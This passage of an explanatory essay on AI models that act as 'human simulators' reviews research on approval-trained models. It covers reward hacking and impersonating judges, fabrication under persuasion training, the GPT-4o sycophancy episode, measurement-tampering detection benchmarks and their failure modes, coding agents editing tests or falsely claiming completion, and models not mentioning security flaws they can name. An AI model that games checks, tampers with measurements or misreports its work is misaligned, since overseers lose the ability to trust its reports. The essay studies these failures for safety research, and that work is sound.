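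They found the likely reason in the code. The passages in the reading task average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as not containing enough to settle the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. It can't reward correct arguments under these conditions, and the model being trained can't learn to be right, so the model can learn little except how to sound convincing.

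Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training, but only with the general-preference reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could take in that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. The reward rose too, so in this setting the model became more accurate as it got better at earning the judge's approval.

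They also tried the new model and prompts with the story cut short again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, as it had with the original model. This doesn't fit well with their claim that the truncation and the missing story entirely explain the original effect. The change of model or of prompts must also have made a difference, and they didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

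On the programming task, they found that the training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and that a tight length limit may have rewarded dense code. They did not rerun that task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also did not repeat the human study, and don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

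The original authors replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, since real evaluators with little time can't check a long text either, and earlier research on debate between models had also used judges who lacked the full text. They said truncation was common in popular training software and still a practical limit for many companies, though perhaps not for the leading laboratories. They still described the deception as unintended, but accepted that people might disagree about what counts as unintended.

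The reply is reasonable about the judge, since Lang and colleagues studied exactly the case of a judge who lacks the evidence. It is much less convincing about the model being trained, because a model that has seen a tenth of the story has no superior knowledge to hold back. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a model could give the right answer but its judge can't recognise it, which is the case that matters for a human simulator. The evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even with the passages in front of them. But it is now doubtful, at least for the reading task, whether well-run training would produce such answers.

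### A judge weaker than the model

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests that case better, although the judge is a language model. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to monitor the training. The trained model was slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems at first but soon became better, so it could have earned its reward by solving them correctly.

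The accuracy of the model rewarded for the judge's approval rose at first, peaking at about 73%, compared with 77% for a model rewarded for correct answers. Its accuracy then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. As in the invented table above, optimising for approval improved results for a while and then made them worse. Burns and colleagues had found a similar peak in their weak-to-strong experiments, and in both cases nobody could tell when to stop without the right answers.

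The model used crude tricks: it adopted an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and impersonated the judge or another participant. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonation by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the model learned to exploit it sooner.

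They also trained the model on a fifth of the data to test what it could apply to new problems. Its ability to persuade the judge carried over more easily than its skill at mathematics. Their explanation is that each problem needs its own mathematics, whereas the model can exploit the same weakness in the judge on nearly all of them. If that is right, a model that can fool its evaluators in even a few cases may learn a method that works on almost any problem.

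Few human examiners would be fooled by a solution containing remarks falsely attributed to the examiner, so the study is weak evidence of how quickly people would fail. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between two related models may differ in kind from the gap between people and a superhuman AI. They mainly study a remedy in which the same model also learns to criticise solutions before the judge votes. This kept accuracy near its peak for much longer.

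Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that the same pressure can also make a model less accurate about the facts. Using records of criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, they had small language models play the prosecutor and a larger model play the juror. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence, argued in three rounds, and earned a reward that depended almost entirely on how far the juror had moved towards conviction.

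After 100 steps of training against a juror who began at a 10% chance of conviction, the prosecutors became far more persuasive. The smaller of the two main models raised the juror's estimate by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressing the juror to change their mind, rose by more than 25%. The models also invented more facts when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

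Logical argument and fabrication were both associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward did not depend on which was used. False information appeared in nearly every trial after training against a stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials after training against a neutral one.

Wei and colleagues then asked the prosecutors whether their fabricated claims were true. The fabrications became more blatant as training went on, yet later versions of the models were worse at recognising the same fabrications as false. The simulator in the SmartVault is supposed to represent the theft accurately even though it gives the wrong answer. These models seem to have partly lost their accurate representation of the facts. If so, a developer who later found a way to extract their latent knowledge would recover less of it. The language model that served as the juror also identified the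 fabrications, so the counts depend on how accurately it judged them.

### Approval from real people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to language models that tried to change their minds on political issues. In part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is about as direct a test as anyone has run of choosing outputs by a simulated human reaction and then trying them on real people.

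With open models from the Llama family, the method increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Both effects are small, but the method only chose among a dozen replies. On the leading commercial models, it increased the change in opinion by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and the reward model had less to choose from. Simply training the Llama models to copy earlier successful conversations made them more accurate and no more persuasive.

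The false claims may not have done the persuading. People responded to replies packed with facts, and a model that makes more factual claims may also get more of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. So in this case the pressure rewarded something that came with falsehood, though not clearly falsehood itself, and nothing in the reward counted against the errors.

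The clearest case outside the laboratory is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

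The update made several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers. This diagnosis is plausible, and OpenAI had access to the details, but it published no comparison that separates the ratings from the other changes.

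The failure of the checks before release is better documented. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old version. The trial users liked it, so the company released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But the trial partly measured the quality that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win users' approval was likely to pass. The testers' unease was a stronger warning because they judged the model in a different way.

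Flattery is also fairly easy to notice, and OpenAI could see that something was wrong within two days of the full release. Users wouldn't complain about a hidden error of the kind Lang and colleagues describe, because they wouldn't see it. OpenAI has since committed to holding back a release if it has concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

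## Would it say that a sensor had been tampered with?

A human simulator reports tampering only if a person looking at the same evidence would notice it. It would report a thief who threw a coat over the camera, but not one who fed the camera a convincing picture of the diamond.

Measurement tampering means making sensors, tests or other checks show success when the real goal is unmet. It is the clearest case of a model concealing something without intending to. The simulator gives the answer a person would give, even though the SmartVault's predictor has already accounted for the trick. That false answer protects the thief and sounds as sincere as a true one.

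The missing facts are not hard to understand. As Christiano and colleagues point out, people know what it means for a camera not to show what is happening in a room, and the question is about the room rather than the AI's motives. An owner who got an honest answer could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

### Turning the problem into a test

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes four datasets that researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built to test whether developers could recover this kind of information from a model. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no checks on whether some outcome occurred, and a label that records whether it really did. A language model first learns to predict the checks from the text, including the checks that give false results, so it has the same role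 as the SmartVault's predictor. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector of the real outcome without training it on the true labels.

In the trusted part of the data, the checks always match the truth. These examples stand for situations simple enough for people to understand completely. In the untrusted part, some checks are wrong and the developers don't know which. Roger and colleagues have in mind an AI that starts by imitating people, when its actions are easy to follow. Later it learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and its actions may no longer be easy to follow.

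An untrusted example that passes every check is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. The researchers score a detector by how often it rates a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake one. This score, called AUROC, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. A human simulator that judged only from the checks would rate every real and fake positive the same and score 0.5.

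| Dataset | What the text contains | The checks | How a fake positive arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault | Greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed contents | The diamond is gone, but substitutes or altered functions satisfy the checks |
| Generated stories | A story by GPT-4 about an AI told to earn a certain profit by a deadline | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | The AI fakes the profit |
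| Text properties | A passage and a list of rules for editing it, each with a condition | Whether the edited passage has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The last rule doesn't apply, but other rules add similar features |
| Function correctness | A programming task, some tests and a program | Whether the program passes each test | A wrong program passes every test |

The last dataset includes a program that should add two numbers but doubles the first one instead. It passes both its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody has interfered with anything, so this is tampering only in a loose sense, but of the four datasets it is the closest to a problem that programmers actually have. The stories are closer to judging an AI's plans. Their weakness is that GPT-4 also supplied the true labels. Each story stops before anyone carries out the plan, and GPT-4 answered whether the money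 would really end up in the account.

### The vault in Python

In the diamond dataset, the vault is a Python list that starts with one item, a diamond whose shine and hardness are both 5. After the protector and the robber have acted, the program prints the greatest shine and the greatest hardness in the vault, and the vault's contents as text. The owner hopes to see 5, 5 and the word "Diamond". In one of Roger and colleagues' examples, the program goes as follows.

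| What happens | What the vault holds | Effect on the checks |
|---|---|---|
| The program starts | Diamond | All three would pass |
| The protector replaces the shine function with one that always returns 5 | Diamond | The shine check now passes whatever the vault holds |
| The protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list | Rock, diamond | The hardness check would pass with the rock alone |
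| The protector replaces the function that describes the vault with one that always lists a diamond | Rock, diamond | The contents check now passes whatever the vault holds |
| The robber takes the last item | Rock | All three pass |

The printed results are exactly what an untouched vault would produce. A person who sees only those results concludes that the diamond is safe. A simulator of that person gives the same answer, but a direct translator answers that the diamond is gone.

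If the protector had put the rock at the end of the list instead, the robber would have taken the rock and left the diamond, and the program would have printed the same three results. The owner could not tell the two cases apart by studying the printout.

This variation also shows a difficulty in extracting latent knowledge. To predict the printout, a model has to work out that two functions are false and that something hard is still in the vault, but not where the diamond went. Roger and colleagues hoped that predicting the checks would require their models to calculate the true outcome, but they acknowledge that no simple test can confirm this. They left cases like the variation out of the scoring. For the programming tasks, they suggest that a model could predict each test by looking for mistakes in the code it runs, without checking whether the whole program is correct. If so, the model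 has no hidden knowledge of the program's correctness for a better reporter to reveal.

### How well the detectors worked

Roger and colleagues estimated an upper limit on performance by training on the true labels, which real developers would not have. They compared it with the results of several methods that use only the text, the checks and the division into trusted and untrusted examples. Most of these methods use a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activity of a larger model.

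| Method | How it works | Score on the diamond dataset | Result on the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose checks disagree | 0.93 | Best of the methods |
| Dirtiness probe | Learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the bet that fakes are the strangest | 0.91 | Better than simple baselines |
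| Probing after concept erasure | Removes the model's internal signal that all the checks pass, then learns from trusted examples | Above 0.89 on average | Better than simple baselines |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Retrains the model's overall verdict without the untrusted examples in which every check passes | 0.89 | Poor |

The paper is inconsistent about the diamond dataset, stating in one passage that four methods came close to the ceiling and in another that none did. On the stories, training on the true labels gave almost perfect results, and no other method came near them. On the text-properties dataset, the first two methods in the table beat the simple baselines but remained well below the ceiling. On the programming tasks, none of the four beat the simplest baselines, though even training on the true labels did badly.

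The most successful method trains a probe on failed attempts at tampering. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the footage conflicts, and everyone can see that something is wrong. The probe learns to recognize such cases from the model's internal activity, and the researchers then apply it to cases in which all the checks agree. They hope that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model, even though the two look nothing alike from outside.

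Training on easy cases alone was less reliable. On the stories, a probe trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so it usually rated the fakes above the real successes. It had learned some feature that accompanied success in the simple stories and fraud in the complicated ones. This is a small but direct warning about training a reporter where people know the answers and hoping it stays honest elsewhere.

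In one variant of the stories, the best detector, a probe, began to behave like a human simulator. The researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's checks would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the probe failed. Roger and colleagues think it had learned to detect whether the auditor *would find* evidence of tampering, not whether there was any. Training a whole model from scratch to recognise the evidence worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. The researchers point out that the added passage was unrealistic, but a capable AI might well work out for itself what an auditor would notice.

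Asking a model directly carries the same risk. GPT-4 can say whether the AI in a story really made the money, since its answers were used as the labels. But Roger and colleagues doubt that asking would work when a model knows more than people do. Its training text contains many examples of what people would conclude, but none in which the answer to "is there a diamond?" depended on superhuman understanding.

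Even with a score of 0.93, the detector rates the fake above the real positive in 7 out of 100 random pairs. That could be good enough to filter a fixed collection of plans, which is what these experiments tested. They did not include a search for plans that would get past the detector, and such a search would favour the fakes that the detector rates highly.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via* (2025) later reran the evidence-of-tampering probe on two of the four datasets and got higher scores, 0.985 for the diamonds and 0.961 for the stories. It gives the original scores as 0.95 and 0.86. (The 0.93 in the table above comes from Roger and colleagues' discussion of where to set a cut-off.) The improvement may be due to small differences in how the two teams trained their predictors, and the 2025 paper warns against comparing the numbers directly. Still, the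 old method apparently works better than the first results suggested.

The paper's own method, ACE, doesn't need failed attempts at tampering. It trains classifiers that agree on the trusted examples but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one classifier learns whether the checks pass and another learns whether the diamond is there. ACE came within 1% of the probe on the diamonds and did somewhat worse on the stories. It never used the results of the untrusted checks, which could matter a great deal if an AI is so skilled that its tampering never fails. But the developers have to assume that the checks and the truth differ in some minimum share of cases, and the classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant.

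*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) belongs to a line of work that tries to detect when a model has produced an output by an unusual internal process, without fully understanding that process. Such methods could in principle flag a camera reading that looks normal only because of tampering. Researchers usually test them on backdoors, which are hidden triggers they plant in a model themselves, because they have no ready supply of models that deceive naturally. A method that detects planted backdoors may not detect tampering that a model discovers on its own.

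*RH-Detect* (2026) measures how well language models recognise reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. Of the six models, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.962, and GPT-5 Nano scored lowest, at 0.817. The four stronger models were nearly perfect at recognising tampering with the reward itself. They did worst on a small set of cases in which a model exploited a flaw in its surroundings. These scores use the same measure as the 2023 ones but a different task, so they don't show that anyone has solved the earlier problem.

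### Would more sensors help?

If the AI can fool one camera, the owner could install ten and have some of them watch the others. The extra cameras would improve a simulator's answer as much as a person's judgment, since the simulator's answer follows from the evidence people have. If even one sensor still showed an empty pedestal, that would change what a person concludes, and therefore the simulator's answer.

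Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but give two reasons not to rely on them. The defence may fail against a powerful system that carries out sufficiently complex plans, and nobody can be sure in advance that it will work. It also makes people compete with the system they built to protect the diamond. They would have to keep adding sensors while the system searches for plans that fool them and withholds information it has.

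Extra sensors help mainly when no single trick can defeat them all. Suppose the SmartVault's search finds a million plans that involve tampering, and each sensor misses one plan in ten, independently of the others. With three sensors, about 1,000 plans get past them all. With nine, there is only about one chance in 1,000 that any plan does. But if one plan in 1,000 takes over the computer that records every sensor, about 1,000 plans succeed however many sensors the owner connects to it. A scale under the pedestal with its own wiring and its own recorder would help more than a tenth camera.

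These figures are invented, and real sensors can stop failing independently during the search. Two cameras that fail on different nights against ordinary burglars may fail together when a machine chooses plans that make both pictures look right.

Extra sensors also make failed tampering visible, because their readings can contradict each other. A single detailed record, such as a video, can also contain contradictions, but a single yes-or-no check can't. The best detector in the 2023 experiments learned from such contradictions. However, an AI rewarded for consistent readings has an incentive to avoid partial tampering, so the examples the detector needs may become scarce. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering to supply more examples. Their approach also has trouble when someone other than the AI attacks the sensors, because signs of an attack don't show whether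 the AI stopped it.

Some work is much easier to measure than other work. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the Redwood team's own summary, gives the example of an AI that runs a power plant. The AI might buy electricity elsewhere and resell it, or hack the meters, but these are concrete events that other instruments could detect within days. The team argues that such measurements would be enough to oversee many tasks if the AI didn't tamper with them, but not research whose value people can't recognise until it is finished.

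A reader who reviewed the summary doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. The doubt seems justified for tasks that produce advice or arguments, because the wisdom of a proposed economic policy can't be measured the way a diamond's weight can.

### Coding agents and their tests

Automated tests serve as sensors in software development, and a coding agent often has permission to edit them. When a test fails, the agent can fix the program, change the test so that the broken program passes, or change nothing and report that the work is done.

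Anthropic measures the first kind of cheating by giving its Claude models coding tasks that have no honest solution. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 from the model's system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new model. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the card's comparison with other Claude models.

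| Model | Attempts to cheat when told not to | Attempts to cheat by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | 45% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests each comes from only about 40 attempts. Small differences between models could therefore easily be due to chance, though the drop from 45% to 12.5% is probably real. The rate also depends on the kind of task. According to *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview cheated on 13.3% of impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface.

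A model can also mislead the user directly, without tampering with the tests, by falsely claiming to have completed a task. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Bowkis and colleagues cite the same 29% figure from OpenAI's system card.

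Rates on impossible tasks are much higher than users should expect day to day, because the tests leave no honest way to succeed. Figures from real work are lower but cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, the company's later model GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. The rate was higher than for GPT-5.5. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored inside the company. That figure doesn't include altered tests or false claims to have finished a task.

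In these cases, checks on systems that people use gave results that didn't match reality, but this doesn't show that any of the models simulates a human. An agent rewarded in training whenever its tests passed could learn to change the tests without predicting what a reviewer would think. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour partly to overeagerness to finish the task, which is a simpler explanation than simulating a human. Many false claims of completion would also be poor simulations of human judgment, since a user who ran the program would immediately see that it was unfinished.

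A simulator could still make the cheating more harmful. If a company used one to review code based on test results, the simulator would approve work with altered tests as readily as a human reviewer who saw only those results.

An experiment could come closer to identifying simulation by varying what the reviewer can see. Researchers could let an agent work with an altered test, show the alteration to the reviewer in half the runs, and tell the agent whether the reviewer had seen it. They would then ask the agent whether the program works. A human simulator would admit the fault when the reviewer had seen the alteration and report success otherwise. An agent that merely exaggerates would report success in both cases. A deliberate liar might behave like the simulator, so the researchers would also have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

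## Would it warn of security flaws that code reviewers miss?

A program can pass every test its makers wrote and still let a stranger read its users' private files. To catch such vulnerabilities, many software teams have another programmer review each change before it goes into the product. A human simulator trained on those reviewers' verdicts would warn of the vulnerabilities they usually notice and approve code with the ones they usually miss.

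### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed about 140 lines of Java code that managed employees' holidays. Eighty of them reviewed a version with a textbook flaw called SQL injection, in which the code puts a user's text straight into a database command and so lets the user alter the command. Fifty-two (65%) found it. The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a number without checking it, so that someone could benefit by entering a negative one. Only 14 (21%) found that flaw, although checking the input would have fixed either.

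The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and asked them to look again. Twenty more found it, but 60 still didn't. Many of the 20 said they had needed a reminder to think about security.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested that explanation on 150 developers. They planted two flaws in one piece of code: an outdated method of protecting stored passwords, and an error message that copied sensitive data into a log. Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, seven found the first flaw and one found the second. The reviewer who found the second worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Of the 117 reviewers told to look for security problems, 62% found the first and 46% the second. Some of them also got a security checklist, which made no further difference.

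These reviewers had no stake in the code, so they may have been less careful than they are at work. But the planted flaws were simpler than many real ones. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from two real projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. Reviewers raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of weakness. However, they discussed memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, less often than the projects' past vulnerabilities would suggest.

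### Old flaws that models have found

Some of the flaws that AI models found in 2026 had been in important software for decades. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* lists another, 16 years old, in the video software FFmpeg. The Hacker News (2026) later reported that OpenAI's models had been used to find a 23-year-old memory error in OpenBSD.

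Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found a large jump in the ability to turn flaws into working attacks. The review could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice, because spending on looking for them surged at the same time as the number reported rose.

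Later figures confirm the rise but don't remove that doubt. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared companies in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology companies that could not join. Relative to those companies, the ones with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they took no longer to fix them. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of extra searching.

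In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, which runs roughly 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two memory errors that could let an outsider run code on a server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Google's Wiz team independently found both a few weeks later using Google and OpenAI models. The flaws had survived for years (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) reports that researchers had suspected a problem as early as 2024 but could not work out how anyone would exploit it until AI helped. Calif said its own knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model's help.

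A perfect human simulator would not have reported the OpenBSD flaw. It would have called the code safe, as people had for 27 years. So the strongest current models are not simply simulating reviewers, at least when asked to look for vulnerabilities. The same may not be true when they are asked for an ordinary code review, which is a vaguer request.

### The same code, two answers

Suppose a company asks two equally capable models to review a function that reserves memory for a list of pictures. The function multiplies the number of pictures by the size of each one. If there are enormously many pictures, the result is too large for the computer to store, and the part it keeps may be small. The function then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) found this kind of mistake in code from all seven models tested.

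Both reviewing models detect that the multiplication can go wrong. The direct translator reports the flaw and suggests checking the number before multiplying. The human simulator reports that the code is safe, because experienced reviewers usually approve functions like this.

A real reviewer might well have approved it too. But the two experiments make it easy to calculate how a group of reviewers differs from a simulator of the group. The table is for five reviewers who read the same code, assuming that their chances of finding the flaw are independent. The simulator gives whichever verdict most reviewers would give.

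| Flaw, and what reviewers were told | Reviewers who found it | Chance that at least one of five finds it | Simulator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, no instructions | 65% | Over 99% | Warns |
| Unchecked number, no instructions | 21% | 70% | Approves |
| Outdated password protection, no instructions | 21% | 70% | Approves |
| Sensitive data in a log, no instructions | 3% | 14% | Approves |
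| Outdated password protection, told to look for security problems | 62% | 99% | Warns |
| Sensitive data in a log, told to look for security problems | 46% | 95% | Approves |

The simulator gives the verdict that most reviewers would give. This makes it better than a single reviewer at catching SQL injection, which most reviewers notice but any one of them may occasionally overlook. But when most reviewers would miss a flaw, the simulator misses it every time, while a single reviewer would occasionally catch it. Asking the simulator five times doesn't help, since it gives the same verdict each time. A simulator that varied its verdicts as reviewers do would avoid this problem, but a model rewarded for matching reviewers' labels does best by always giving the more common one.

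Real colleagues often share the same training and its gaps, so the chances in the third column are probably too high. The table also shows how much the request matters. A simulator of people looking for security problems would catch the outdated password protection, but a simulator of the same people doing a general review would approve it.

### Flaws that models can name but don't mention

Coding agents show a similar gap between what they find when asked and what they mention unprompted. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built 20 tasks from five real software projects. For each task, they removed code at the site of a known memory error and asked an agent to rewrite it. They ran every task in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere was safer and one where it was less safe. All five models reproduced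 the old flaw more often in the less safe version. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that built successfully and avoided the flaw fell from 91% to 42%, and the average drop across models was 35 percentage points.

The researchers then asked three of the models to review the flawed code they had just written and report any bugs. An answer counted only if it named the actual flaw. The researchers also checked whether each model had warned of the flaw in the message it sent after finishing the task.

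| Model | Named the flaw when asked to review | Warned of it unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 11.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 0% |

When Sun and colleagues asked the models why they had written the code that way, about three-quarters of the answers cited existing code with a similar flaw.

Blain and Noiseux found much the same with older models. They asked the models to review the security of 89 programs the models had written, all with proven flaws, and the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. The test included no safe programs, so it doesn't show how often the models would have called safe code vulnerable.

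This gap predates coding agents. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but the measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge they could not or did not express.

The experiments don't show whether the agents stayed silent because they were human simulators. Sun and colleagues describe a mismatch between what the agents know and what they do, but the agents may not have recognised the flaw when they sent the finished code. A second look can let a model notice something it had missed, as the warning did for 20 of the human reviewers. Even if the agents had already recognised the flaw, they could have been following the project's style without predicting what any reviewer would think.

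An earlier experiment gives a slightly better clue. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave 300 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Every question included vulnerable code, but the researchers didn't ask the models to look for vulnerabilities. People on the site had pointed out the flaw in half the questions, and the models warned of it in 30% of those on average. They warned of it in only 13.7% of the rest, where nobody had pointed it out.

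The models warned mainly where people had warned, as a human simulator would. However, they may have seen the original discussions in training, and the flaws that people notice may just be easier to notice. The researchers had also changed the variable names in the second half of the questions.

An AI sometimes fails to warn of a security flaw because it doesn't recognize it. In *SecProbe* (2026), no combination of model and software fully passed more than 30% of attempts at a set of 353 security repair tasks. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that an AI review feature often missed serious flaws and commented mostly on minor issues such as style and typing errors. Some of the human reviewers also said they had been reading for style, so a strong model that imitated them would leave the same kind of comments as a weak one.

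### Why the same mistake could do more damage

The picture-list function is equally faulty whether a human reviewer or a simulator approves it. The simulator may still do more damage, because a popular one could review far more code than any one person. Sun and colleagues cite Google's statement that agents generate 75% of its new code, and a 2026 survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily at work.

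Much AI-written code is probably vulnerable, though the rate depends heavily on the task. Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 500 requests each for security-sensitive code, and their checker flagged 55.8% of the resulting programs. They founded the company that makes the checker, and the models were not the strongest available. But for 1,055 of the 3,500 programs, a mathematical solver found a specific input that would trigger the fault, and six of the seven flaws they tested caused real failures. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites a benchmark in which attackers could exploit about half of the server programs that otherwise worked correctly.

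It is less clear whether newer models write safer code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of samples failed and newer, larger models did no better, while Sun and colleagues cite work in which newer generations produced fewer vulnerabilities. In their own experiment, the same model did very well or rather badly depending on the surrounding code, which suggests that averages may mislead. The experiment also shows how mistakes could multiply. If a simulator approves a flawed function, later agents may copy it, and the simulator will approve the copies.

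People may also stop checking. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Only two of the developers caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. One of the two successful developers asked the assistant whether there were other security concerns, and it raised one the developer hadn't considered. A human simulator would have answered with whatever a reviewer would have thought of. Fourteen sessions are too few to give a reliable rate, and the study did not test whether a model's approval makes developers less likely to check. If a flaw is missed because a simulator replaced a second reviewer, the result is worse than human review would have produced.

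The comparison changes again once attackers have capable models. When reviewers and attackers were both human, attackers must have overlooked many of the same flaws that reviewers did. An attacker's model is unlikely to be a human simulator, because the attacker can see whether an attack works. Calif said it had used only generally available models to study PHP, so attackers could have used the same ones. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that details of the PHP flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and that several security companies saw attempts to exploit them before the fixes came out.

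A company with only human reviewers has the same disadvantage against these attackers. The simulator makes it worse if the company believes its model is as good as the attacker's and so doesn't look for a better one.

In Mosk's results, companies with access to a model that reports what it finds disclosed many more vulnerabilities that nobody was attacking. Largely for that reason, the share of their disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, so the extra disclosures apparently didn't help attackers, which had been a reasonable fear. It is too early to say how many attacks they prevented.

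### Testing the code instead of asking for an opinion

Computers can settle some security questions without a human judge. If an input crashes a program or returns another user's records, the flaw is real whatever reviewers think of the code. Developers can therefore reward a model for demonstrating flaws rather than for agreeing with people. Sun and colleagues scored their agents similarly, by running each rebuilt program on an input known to trigger the original memory error.

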